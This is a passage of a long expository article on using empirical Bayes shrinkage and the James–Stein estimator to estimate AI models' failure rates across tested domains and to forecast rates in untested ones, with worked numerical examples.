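# Empirical Bayes shrinkage of AI failure rates, and what it can say about untested domains

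## What is being estimated, and the terms needed

Empirical Bayes shrinkage is a statistical method for estimating many similar quantities at once, such as the accident rates of individual drivers, the batting averages of baseball players or the failure rates of an AI model in different uses. It starts with a separate, noisy estimate of each quantity, then moves every estimate toward an average for the whole group by an amount calculated from the data. Herbert Robbins founded the approach in the 1950s (Zhang, 2003, *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*). Its best-known formula, the James–Stein estimator, came from separate work by Charles Stein and Willard James.

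Shrinkage is attractive for AI evaluation because test data are often scarce. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They designed *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

An evaluator might have a dozen test suites for one model. Each suite is a set of prompts or tasks, scored pass or fail, that represents one domain, meaning a kind of use such as medical advice or coding in Python. Out of a few hundred prompts per suite, the model might fail four in one suite, none in another and eleven in a third. After release, people use the model for property contracts, veterinary questions and many other things that no suite covers. These uses are new domains, and the twelve with suite data are tested domains.

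Every domain, tested or new, has a failure rate, which is the long-run share of its inputs on which the model fails. This rate depends on what counts as a failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary software fails when it departs from its specification, but a language model has no specification. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only with a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring method.

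### Three targets

"The failure rate" can mean the rate in one tested domain, the average rate in actual use, or the rate in a new domain, and estimating each requires different data.

θᵢ is the true failure rate in tested domain i. The test suite for that domain gives direct evidence about θᵢ. For example, six failures in 300 prompts suggest a rate near 2%. Even this estimate goes beyond the data, because it uses the 300 prompts to represent all inputs of their kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on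 the wider universe. That universe still consists of questions like the ones in the benchmark, so it doesn't include a new domain.

The average rate in use depends on a second ingredient, the traffic mix: the shares of real use that fall in each domain. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile. If k suites covered every domain, and wᵢ stood for the share of use in domain i, the average would be

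w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ.

Suites supply estimates of the θs. The weights have to come from records of what people do with the model, and they can matter as much as the rates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 9% of items in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 45% in RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. The model would fail about 13% of the time if users sent nine BoolQ-like questions for every RACE-H-like one, and about 41% of the time if those proportions were reversed.

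An evaluator who pools all the prompts implicitly assumes that users' traffic has the same mix of domains as the test set. Luettgau and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Pooling the items gives a success rate of roughly 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. Weighting the two domains equally gives roughly 66%. Either figure might be far from the success rate for a real group of users.

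The evaluator has no test counts for θ₀, the failure rate in a new domain, but it still affects the overall rate because some real use always falls outside the test suites. Suppose the tested domains average 1.5% and a fifth of real use is untested. If the model fails on 1% of the untested inputs, the overall rate is 1.4%; if it fails on 10%, the overall rate is 3.2%. The suite results cannot directly distinguish these cases, but they do give the evaluator twelve noisy observations, one per tested domain, of how high or low a domain's rate can be. Testing another thousand Python prompts would make one of these observations more precise but would not add another domain.

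### A model with two levels

Getting from the twelve tested domains to any statement about θ₀ takes an assumption that connects them. The usual one is a two-level model:

θᵢ ~ G

yᵢ | θᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

The symbol ~ means "is a random draw from". In the first line, each domain's true failure rate θᵢ is a random draw from a distribution G. In the second, the model responds to the nᵢ prompts in that domain's suite and fails each one independently with probability θᵢ, for a total of yᵢ failures. The evaluator sees yᵢ and nᵢ but not θᵢ.

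G is the prior, the distribution of true failure rates across domains. Its centre is the pooled mean, and its spread is the between-domain variance, A. The second line adds sampling variance, which arises because each suite's observed rate comes from testing finitely many inputs. Observed rates therefore vary more than true ones, and much of the statistical work is separating the two sources of variation.

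The analyst chooses the shape of G. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They describe it by its mean and a strength, which acts like a number of extra test results. Luettgau and colleagues use a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, which replaces a rate θ with log(θ/(1 − θ)) so that no estimated rate can fall below 0 or above 1.

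The two groups also disagree about how widely to share information between fields, which matters more for new domains. Luettgau and colleagues let coding and reasoning share a prior, so that results in one inform estimates in the other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues share information only inside a broad field, for instance between Python and C++, and treat fields such as coding and law as independent. They reason that coding draws on symbolic manipulation and law on narrative and normative interpretation, so failures in one are weak evidence about the other. If that is right, a dozen suites in other fields would barely help predict results on a first legal one. But tasks under the same label can also differ widely. GPT-4o's scores on the two reading sets, both filed under reasoning, differ by 36 percentage points, while its score on one of them, RACE-H, is only 8 points above its score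 on one of the coding sets. The other three models in that experiment show no such gap between the reading sets.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

An evaluator can use the counts to estimate the failure rates in the tested domains in three ways. No pooling treats the domains as unrelated and uses each domain's observed rate as its estimate. Complete pooling assumes that all domains have the same rate and uses the overall average as the estimate for each. Partial pooling lets the rates differ but uses results from all the suites to estimate each rate.

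A case study for the statistical language Stan compares these on data from 18 baseball players, each with 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season. Without pooling, the estimated chances of a hit range from 0.17 to 0.40. With complete pooling, every player gets 0.27, and the 80% interval, from 0.25 to 0.29, is far too narrow to describe how much players vary. Over the rest of the season, the players' averages ranged from 0.20 to 0.35, so they did differ, though by less than in their first 45 at-bats.

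Partial pooling expresses the compromise as a weighted average:

estimate for domain i = Bᵢ × pooled mean + (1 − Bᵢ) × observed rate,

where Bᵢ = Vᵢ / (Vᵢ + A) and Vᵢ is the sampling variance of suite i. The weight B, between 0 and 1, is the shrinkage factor. An infinite A makes B zero, which is no pooling, and an A of zero makes B one, which is complete pooling. (Notation varies: Zhang uses B in this sense, while *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the opening chapter of Bradley Efron's textbook on large-scale inference, gives the letter to the weight on the observation.)

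Suppose a suite has 12 failures in 300 prompts, an observed rate of 4%. The pooled mean is 2%, and true rates vary between domains with a standard deviation of one percentage point. In squared percentage points, A is 1 and the sampling variance is about 1.28, so B is 0.56 and the estimate is 2.9%. With 120 failures in 3,000 prompts, the observed rate would be the same, but B would be 0.11 and the estimate 3.8%, because estimates from larger suites are shrunk less toward the pooled mean.

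*PEBS* (2026) already uses the same formula elsewhere in AI development, for the people whose ratings train a model. It pulls each rater's estimate toward the pooled estimate, most strongly for raters with few ratings. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes two-level models like this as well established in the natural and social sciences but largely absent from AI evaluation.

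The no-pooling approach gives no estimate for a new domain. Complete pooling gives the common rate but understates how far the new domain's rate could be from it. Partial pooling gives a distribution, the estimated G, which is at least the right kind of answer.

### Empirical Bayes and full Bayes

Partial pooling needs values for the pooled mean and the variance A. Empirical Bayes estimates both from the suites themselves, then applies Bayes' rule as if those estimates were exact. Full Bayes, also called hierarchical Bayes, gives the mean and variance a prior distribution and averages over the values that are plausible given the data.

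With thousands of domains, the two give nearly the same answers. With twelve they may not, because an estimate of A from twelve noisy rates is very uncertain and plain empirical Bayes ignores that uncertainty. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a correction for intervals around a single case, which adds a variance term proportional to 2/(N − 2), where N is the number of other cases. This factor is 0.2 when N is 12 and about 0.002 when N is 1,000.

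Full Bayes carries the uncertainty through, but it requires a prior on the standard deviation between domains. Luettgau and colleagues use one that puts about 95% of the probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, yet their own estimates for coding and reasoning are about 1.8 apart on that scale. The prior does little harm to those two estimates, because thousands of responses outweigh it. But it would keep a forecast for a third domain too close to the mean, because two domains provide very little information about the spread.

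Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this difficulty by using a set of priors instead of one. For example, an assessor might state only that average reliability in a field is between 80% and 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. The method then computes results for every prior that fits this statement and reports the upper and lower bounds.

### Exchangeability

Both versions of Bayes assume that one distribution G produced all the domains. Nobody literally sampled medical advice and Python coding from a distribution, so the assumption needs a defence, and the standard one relies on exchangeability. Domains are exchangeable when swapping their labels would not change what the evaluator expects of their failure rates. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, describes this as a judgement that the labels are "uninformative", meaning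 that the joint probability distribution of the quantities stays the same under every reordering.

Exchangeable domains can have different rates. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* gives a clinical example from Thall and colleagues (2003), in which patients with different sub-types of sarcoma, a cancer, receive the same treatment. The model assumes that the treatment's effects differ between sub-types but are exchangeable and correlated, so a good result in one sub-type raises the expected effect in the others.

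The step from this judgement to a population is a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. If an evaluator would regard the rates as exchangeable however many domains there were, then their joint distribution must have the form

p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = ∫ p(θ₁ | φ) × … × p(θₖ | φ) p(φ) dφ,

which is exactly the distribution of a random sample from one population whose features φ, such as its mean and variance, are unknown. Treating domains as draws from G thus follows from the symmetry of the evaluator's own expectations and requires no physical lottery.

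The theorem proves that a prior exists but, as Bernardo stresses, does not specify which one. It also takes the judgement of exchangeability as given. Bernardo gives the example of patients' responses to a drug at several doses. The whole set should not be treated as exchangeable, but responses within one dose, sex and ethnic group might well be. Forecasting θ₀ requires the new domain to be exchangeable with the tested ones, which an evaluator has reason to doubt if, for example, the test suites cover the uses where people already expected trouble.

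A shrinkage estimate for the tested domains doesn't require assuming that their failure rates come from a common distribution. Zhang distinguishes two problems posed by Robbins. In the compound decision problem, the true rates are fixed unknown numbers, with no assumed population, and the aim is a low total error over those particular cases. In the empirical Bayes problem, the rates are draws from a common distribution. Robbins's solutions to the two are essentially the same, so an evaluator can do the same calculation on the twelve suites under either reading. Only the empirical Bayes reading covers an untested thirteenth domain, because it treats that domain's rate as another draw from the same distribution.

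The James–Stein guarantee applies to the compound problem. Under its conditions, shrinkage lowers the expected total error for the tested quantities whatever their true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. Better estimates for the twelve tested domains therefore don't prove that those domains form a population, or that an untested domain belongs to it. Determining whether the method also informs the estimate for an untested domain requires evidence about how domains relate to one another.

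## Counting failures and their sampling error

The two-level model uses the number of failures, yᵢ, and the number of trials, nᵢ, from each suite. To get them, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure, what counts as one trial and where one domain ends.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) counts an output as a failure unless an automated judge labels it safe and coherent. This includes gibberish as well as harmful answers, so an evaluator who counted only harmful answers would get a lower rate from the same outputs. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers also raises the rate, even if the model hasn't changed.

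The same model can have different failure rates on the same benchmark. For GPT-4o on BoolQ, Luettgau and colleagues' estimates imply a rate between 17% and 20%, about twice the 9% that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found. Different prompts, scoring or model versions could explain the gap. Using one definition of failure and one grader for every suite helps avoid mistaking such differences for differences between domains.

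Kaur uses Anthropic's published results for Claude 2 to illustrate the choice of what to count as a trial. The company tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The failure rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive responses, and the rate per response is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. When a human tester bases each prompt on the model's previous answer, Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

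### Where one domain ends

The between-domain variance A depends on how the evaluator divides the model's uses into domains. Suppose a model's true failure rates in four programming languages are 1%, 3%, 5% and 7%, and each language gets the same amount of use. If each language is its own domain, A is 5 squared percentage points. Merging the first two languages and the last two gives domains with rates of 2% and 6%, and A falls to 4. Merging the first with the last and the middle two with each other gives two domains with rates of 4%, and A falls to zero.

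A forecast for a new domain therefore applies only to domains of similar breadth. The spread in failure rates between coding, law and medicine poorly predicts the spread between Python and C++. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide agent tests into three levels (scenarios, instances and samples), which lets them separate an agent's inconsistency on one task from real differences between tasks.

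Splitting domains more finely also leaves less data in each. The same problem arises when statisticians use shrinkage to estimate averages for small districts from household surveys. *Sampling distributions for complex design variance estimators in a Fay-Herriot model* (2026) warns that when samples are small, treating an estimated sampling variance as exact produces intervals that cover the true value too rarely. The risk is greater for smaller districts because their variance estimates are less precise.

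### Sampling variance and the choice of scale

If a suite's n trials are independent random draws from its domain, the observed failure rate has sampling variance θ(1 − θ)/n, where θ is the true rate. For a true rate of 4% and 200 trials, the variance is 0.000192, and its square root, the standard error, is 1.4 percentage points. The formula holds even if some prompts are harder than others, provided the evaluator draws the prompts at random and tries each one once.

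Since θ is unknown, evaluators usually substitute the observed rate. This is awkward for shrinkage because a suite with few failures gets a small estimated variance, and hence a small shrinkage factor, even if the low count was luck. If a suite has no failures, its estimated variance is zero.

Analysts often avoid this by changing the scale. For small errors, the variance on a new scale is roughly the original variance times the square of the transformation's slope. On the log-odds scale, this gives 1/(nθ(1 − θ)), which analysts estimate as 1/y + 1/(n − y). In 200 trials, the estimate is 0.51 for 2 failures and 0.038 for 31. Low counts get large variances, the reverse of what happens with raw rates. The approximation is poor when a suite has only a few failures, and if it has none, the observed log-odds are infinite.

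The arcsine transform is

z = 2 arcsin(√p),

where p is the observed rate and the result is in radians. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so squaring the slope and multiplying by the binomial variance cancels the unknown rate and leaves 1/n. Every suite with 200 trials then has a sampling variance of about 0.005, whatever its failure rate. To return to a rate, the analyst computes sin²(z/2). Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used a shifted and rescaled version for the 18 baseball players, as *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) describes.

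The 1/n approximation to the variance of z is less accurate when failures are rare. With 200 trials, the actual variance is about 6% above 1/n at a true failure rate of 4%, and more than 50% above it at a rate of 1%. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) recommends replacing y/n with (y + 1/4)/(n + 1/2), which brings the variance at 1% to within about 2% of 1/n. This correction also fails if the suite is small enough or the rate low enough. When the expected number of failures is one half, the variance of the corrected z is only slightly more than half of 1/n.

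The arcsine scale is also bounded, at 0 and π, while a normal prior is unbounded. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* gives this as a reason to prefer log-odds for modelling differences between groups. The arcsine scale may therefore be better than log-odds for describing sampling error but worse for describing G.

### A worked example with ten suites

The calculations in later sections use an invented data set. An evaluator tested one model on ten suites of 200 prompts, one suite per domain, and recorded 80 failures in 2,000 trials, an overall rate of 4.0%.

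| Suite | Failures out of 200 | Observed rate | Binomial standard error (percentage points) | Arcsine value z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.70 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.86 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.99 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.99 | 0.284 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5% | 1.10 | 0.318 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.21 | 0.348 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.30 | 0.376 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.0% | 1.39 | 0.403 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.0% | 1.54 | 0.451 |
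| 10 | 31 | 15.5% | 2.56 | 0.809 |

The arcsine values use the formula without the quarter correction, and each has a nominal standard error of 0.071. Suite 10 accounts for 39% of the failures. Seven of the ten suites have observed rates below the overall rate of 4.0%.

### Why the binomial variance is often too small

Test results are often not independent. An evaluator may write ten versions of one prompt, and a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. The usual correction multiplies the binomial variance by the design effect,

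1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of results in a group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. The factor is m − 1 because each result is correlated with that many others. Kaur gives the example of groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, for which the design effect is 1.9. A suite of 200 prompts then carries about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the standard error at a 4% failure rate rises from 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

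*Cluster‐randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives two equivalent ways to apply the correction. The analyst can divide the numbers of failures and trials by the design effect, which leaves the rate unchanged, or multiply the standard error by the square root of the design effect. Kaur considers the effective sample size an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups.

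Some benchmarks need a far larger correction. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation within a rule is 0.90, so the design effect is about 40. For a model with 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Evaluators do not always know which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2026) groups prompts by converting each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clustering similar embeddings. On four sets of adversarial prompts, standard methods overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The paper's model also gives each cluster equal weight, however many prompts it contains, which can change the estimated rate. For one model and attack type,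 the estimated attack success rate fell from 31% to 26%. If real traffic does not divide evenly among the clusters, the new estimate may be no closer to the rate in actual use.

Repeated attempts on one prompt create the same problem. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, 120 prompts produced 2,400 answers. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the effective sample size was 407. More attempts per prompt give a better estimate of the failure rate on that prompt but reveal little about the domain's other prompts. Broadwater treats repeated responses as independent but warns that this may understate the uncertainty.

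Errors by the grader are harder to fix. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an item once tended to misjudge it again. Grader errors also bias the observed failure rate. If the true rate is 2% and a grader misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of passes, the expected observed rate is 2.8%. Neither a larger suite nor a design-effect correction would remove this bias.

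The evaluator must also limit the correction to groups inside a domain, such as paraphrases or repeated attempts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups a benchmark's questions into 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each, to study differences in score between pairs of models. The median correlation within a subject is 0.001, but the groups are so large that the median design effect is 1.88. That correction makes sense for comparing overall scores. If the subjects are the domains, however, the correlation within a subject comes from differences between domains, which A already measures, so it doesn't belong in each domain's sampling variance.

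### Models that include the nesting

An analyst can include the groups in the statistical model instead of correcting the variance afterwards. Keller and colleagues do this in the NIST report AI 800-3 (February 2026), using generalized linear mixed models that estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They test the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks covering science questions, reasoning tasks and knowledge in several languages.

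θᵢ describes performance on the wider universe of similar questions, so it corresponds to what the NIST report calls "generalized accuracy" rather than "benchmark accuracy". The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed. In NIST's comparison on the science benchmark, mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but they rely on more assumptions, and the extra precision is real only if those assumptions are roughly right.

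Mixed models can also show where the variation comes from. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguin data and one about logical fallacies. Results on the penguin task varied more between questions than those on the fallacy task, but less between attempts at the same question, so an evaluator with a fixed budget would gain more there from new questions than from repeated attempts.

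In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues extend the nesting to attempts within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. They report that conventional standard errors are much narrower than the HiBayES intervals and may encourage overconfidence. But they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which should extend about two standard errors on each side. With suites this large, partial pooling barely changes the uncertainty. For the 1,257 coding items, an ordinary 95% binomial interval runs from about 44% to 50%, and the HiBayES interval runs from 44% to 49%.

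The framework's results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, are stronger evidence for modelling the groups. Agents attempted each task ten times and usually passed all ten or failed all ten. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals and two forms of the bootstrap, which estimate uncertainty by resampling either individual items or whole groups. The simple intervals and the item-level bootstrap gave biased performance estimates that could produce false differences between AI models. The group bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted with the amount of data. Estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times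 less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical models. This stability doesn't establish accuracy, because a strong prior can also keep an inaccurate estimate stable.

### Effect on the between-domain variance

Estimates of A start from the observed variance between suites and subtract the part that sampling error explains. If the sampling variance is underestimated, the estimate of A includes the leftover noise. In the ten-suite example, the arcsine values of suites 1 to 9 have a variance of 0.0063. Binomial sampling explains 0.0050 of it, which leaves 0.0013 for true differences between those domains. With a design effect of 1.9, the sampling variance would be 0.0095, which is more than the observed variance. The nine suites would then give no evidence that their domains differ, though suite 10 would still stand out.

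The shrinkage factor for a tested domain, V/(V + A), is then too small because V is too low and A is too high. Bell, in *Examining Sensitivity of Small Area Inferences to Uncertainty About Sampling Error Variances*, calculates the effect of underestimating V when A is known. Underestimating V by half raises the mean squared error by no more than about 10%. If V is five times A and the analyst uses a quarter of the true V, the weight on the suite's own data rises from 0.17 to 0.44, and the mean squared error grows by about 55%. For a new domain, the inflated A makes the predictive interval too wide.

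## Shrinking the tested domains toward a pooled mean

Partial pooling moves each suite's result a fraction B of the way to the pooled mean, where B = V/(V + A). On the arcsine scale, the sampling variance V is about 1/n for a suite of size n, but the evaluator has to estimate the between-domain variance A. The James–Stein rule estimates B directly from the spread of the suites' results, without a separate estimate of A.

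### From Bayes' rule to the James–Stein rule

Suppose that all k suites have the same number of prompts. Let zᵢ be the observed rate of suite i on the arcsine scale, and μᵢ the domain's true rate on that scale. With normal distributions at both levels, the model is

μᵢ ~ N(m, A)

zᵢ | μᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, V),

where m is the pooled mean and the second entry in each bracket is a variance. An evaluator who knew m and A could apply Bayes' rule, which weights the suite's result and the pooled mean by the inverse of their variances:

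estimate of μᵢ = m + (1 − B)(zᵢ − m).

The expected squared error of this estimate is (1 − B)V, compared with V for the suite's own result.

The evaluator doesn't know m or A, but the results carry information about both. Taken together, the two lines of the model imply that each zᵢ is a draw from N(m, V + A). The average of the results, z̄, therefore estimates m. The sum of squared deviations from that average,

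S = (z₁ − z̄)² + … + (zₖ − z̄)²,

has an expected value of (k − 1)(V + A), which suggests (k − 1)V/S as an estimate of B. That estimate is too high on average, because the reciprocal of a noisy quantity tends to exceed the reciprocal of its mean. For normal data, replacing k − 1 with k − 3 removes the bias exactly:

B̂ = (k − 3)V/S.

If the results lie very close together, B̂ can exceed 1. The rule would then push every estimate past the mean, so the suite with the most failures would get the lowest estimate. The usual fix, the positive-part rule, caps B̂ at 1. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, note that the cap lowers the expected total error whatever the true values are.

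Having to estimate m and A reduces the benefit of shrinkage. If the two-level model holds, the uncapped rule achieves, on average, a fraction (k − 3)/k of the error reduction possible if both were known. That is 70% with ten suites and 97% with a hundred.

### The calculation for ten suites

In the ten-suite example, V is 1/200, or 0.005. The arcsine values average 0.372, and S is 0.263, so

B̂ = 7 × 0.005/0.263 = 0.13.

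Each result moves 13% of the way toward 0.372, which corresponds to a failure rate of 3.4%.

| Suite | Observed rate | Shrunk rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 13.5% |

Suite 10's estimate falls by two percentage points, and no other suite's moves by more than a quarter of a point. The shrinkage is mild because the results vary far more than sampling error alone would explain, although suite 10 accounts for 73% of S.

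The shrunk rates average 3.9%, less than the observed average of 4.0%, because averaging on the arcsine scale gives less weight to high rates. An evaluator who needs the shrunk rates to reproduce the total of 80 failures would have to rescale them.

The estimate also depends on getting V right. If the design effect were 1.9, as in the earlier example of grouped prompts, V would be 0.0095, B̂ would rise to 0.25 and the estimate for suite 10 would fall to 11.7%.

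### What the theorem guarantees

The derivation above assumed that the true values came from a normal distribution, but James and Stein proved in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961) that the guarantee holds for any fixed true values.

Their proof is simplest for a target chosen in advance, such as zero, with results measured in units that make V equal to 1. The estimator multiplies each zᵢ by 1 − b/(z₁² + … + zₖ²), for some constant b. Its expected total squared error works out as

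k − [2(k − 2)b − b²] × E[1/(k − 2 + 2J)],

where E means "expected value" and J is a random count from a Poisson distribution, whose mean is half the squared distance between the true values and the target. The raw results have an expected total error of k, so shrinkage helps whenever the square bracket is positive. That requires b to lie between 0 and 2(k − 2), which is possible only with three or more quantities. The bracket is largest at b = k − 2, wherever the true values lie.

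The true values affect only the size of the gain. At b = k − 2, the expected total error is 2 if the target is exactly right, and it rises toward k as the true values move away from the target. Estimating the target from the data uses up one degree of freedom, so k − 2 becomes k − 3 and the guarantee holds only with at least four suites.

Efron and Morris give a bound for this second case. In units of V, the expected total error is at most

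k − (k − 3)²/(k − 3 + D),

where D is the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their own mean, divided by V. With ten suites and identical true rates, shrinkage cuts the expected total from 10 to 3. A rough estimate of D for the example is S/V − 9, or about 44, which gives a bound of 9.0. For suites as scattered as these, the guaranteed saving is therefore about 10%.

Results from other domains can improve an estimate even when they have no connection to it. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain why in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, using a graph of true values against observed ones. Taking each observation as its own estimate amounts to using the line that best predicts observations from true values. An evaluator needs the line that best predicts true values from observations, which is flatter because the observations are noisy. Shrinkage estimates this flatter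 line. When the true values are far apart, the two lines are close together, so shrinkage improves the estimates only slightly.

Shrinkage can lower the expected total error even when the quantities are unrelated. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example in which a statistician estimates the batting averages of 18 baseball players together with the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago. Shrinking all 19 estimates toward their common mean still lowers the expected total error. The same is true if the statistician records the percentage of domestic cars instead, although shrinking that estimate implies moving the foreign percentage in the opposite direction from before.

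The same thing can happen with test suites. If the evaluator recorded passes for suite 10 and failures for the other nine, the suites' rates would look enormously different and B̂ would fall to about 0.01. Suite 10's pass rate would move down slightly toward the mean, so its estimated failure rate would rise from 15.5% to 16.1% instead of falling to 13.5%. The theorem applies to both calculations. Choosing between them requires a judgement that failure rates in different domains resemble one another, and the theorem doesn't depend on that judgement or support it.

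The theorem also does not cover a new domain, because a new domain contributes no term to the sum of errors. A forecast near 3.4% for an eleventh domain would instead depend on the two-level model.

Even for the tested domains, the proof requires independent normal errors with a known variance. James and Stein also handle a common variance estimated from separate data, and they state without proof a version for errors that aren't normal. *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* (1982) rules out an exact guarantee for pass/fail counts, because they have finitely many possible values (201 for a suite of 200 prompts). For example, if a model always failed in half the domains and never failed in the rest, every observed rate would be correct and any shrinkage would add error. For realistic suites, the guarantee is as good as the normal approximation, which is poor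 when failures are rare.

It also applies to errors on the arcsine scale, where the distance from 1% to 2% is about three times the distance from 15% to 16%. A one-percentage-point error at the low end therefore adds about nine times as much to the total squared error.

### One bad estimate among many good ones

Shrinkage can lower the total error while raising the error in some domains. Efron and Morris warn that the expected squared error for a single quantity can be as much as k/4 times that of the raw result, or about 2.5 times with ten suites. This happens when one true value is far from the rest, but not so far that S becomes large enough to eliminate the shrinkage.

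A risk assessor usually cares most about the domain with the highest failure rate, here suite 10's. Total squared error allows a large error there in return for small improvements in the nine safer domains, which don't help the people affected by failures in suite 10's domain. It also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, although underestimating a dangerous failure rate is usually worse. If the true rate in suite 10's domain is 15.5%, the shrunk estimate is too low by about 200 failures per 10,000 uses.

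There is still a case for some shrinkage, since the highest of ten noisy results is probably partly due to bad luck. Under the two-level model, 13.5% is a better estimate than 15.5%. But suite 10 is more than six standard errors from the mean, so luck explains little of the gap. The size of the correction also depends on a normal prior being accurate far from its centre.

Efron and Morris faced the same problem when they used the 18 baseball players' early batting averages to predict the rest of the 1970 season. Albert (2024), in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, recounts that they deliberately included an extreme performer, Roberto Clemente, who had 18 hits in 45 at-bats. They then looked for other players with 45 at-bats so that the sampling variances would be equal.

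The players' averages were close together, and B̂ was 0.79, so the rule moved each average about four-fifths of the way to the mean. Total squared error, in units of the sampling variance, fell from 17.56 for the players' own averages to 5.01. The shrunk estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was an exception. The rule lowered his average from .400 to .290, and he went on to hit .346, so the shrunk estimate was slightly further off than the raw one.

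To protect such cases, Efron and Morris recommend a limited-translation rule. It follows James–Stein until a result would move by more than a set number of standard errors, and then stops. The limit is

c × √(B̂(k − 1)/k),

where c controls how much protection each quantity gets. They chose a value of c, 0.786 for 18 players, that keeps 80% of the expected saving in total error. It cuts the largest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the sampling variance. No estimate could then move by more than about 0.7 standard errors, whereas the full rule had moved Clemente by about 1.5. His limited estimate was .351, very close to what he achieved.

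Limiting the shrinkage raised total error in this data set from 5.0 to about 5.8, still a third of the error without shrinkage. Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, had the largest error under every method. Limiting the shrinkage made that error worse, because his low early average was mostly bad luck and needed as much correction as possible. The rule treats extreme results the same way whether they reflect ability, like Clemente's, or luck, like Munson's, so it reduces the worst expected error but increases the error when an extreme result is a fluke.

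If applied to the ten suites with the same c, the rule would shrink the estimate for suite 10 only to 14.8%, instead of 13.5%. This is approximate because c depends on k. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. In its method, a language model makes several forecasts for each question, and their average is shrunk on the log-odds scale. One setting caps the shrinkage for questions on which the forecasts disagree strongly.

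### Suites of unequal size

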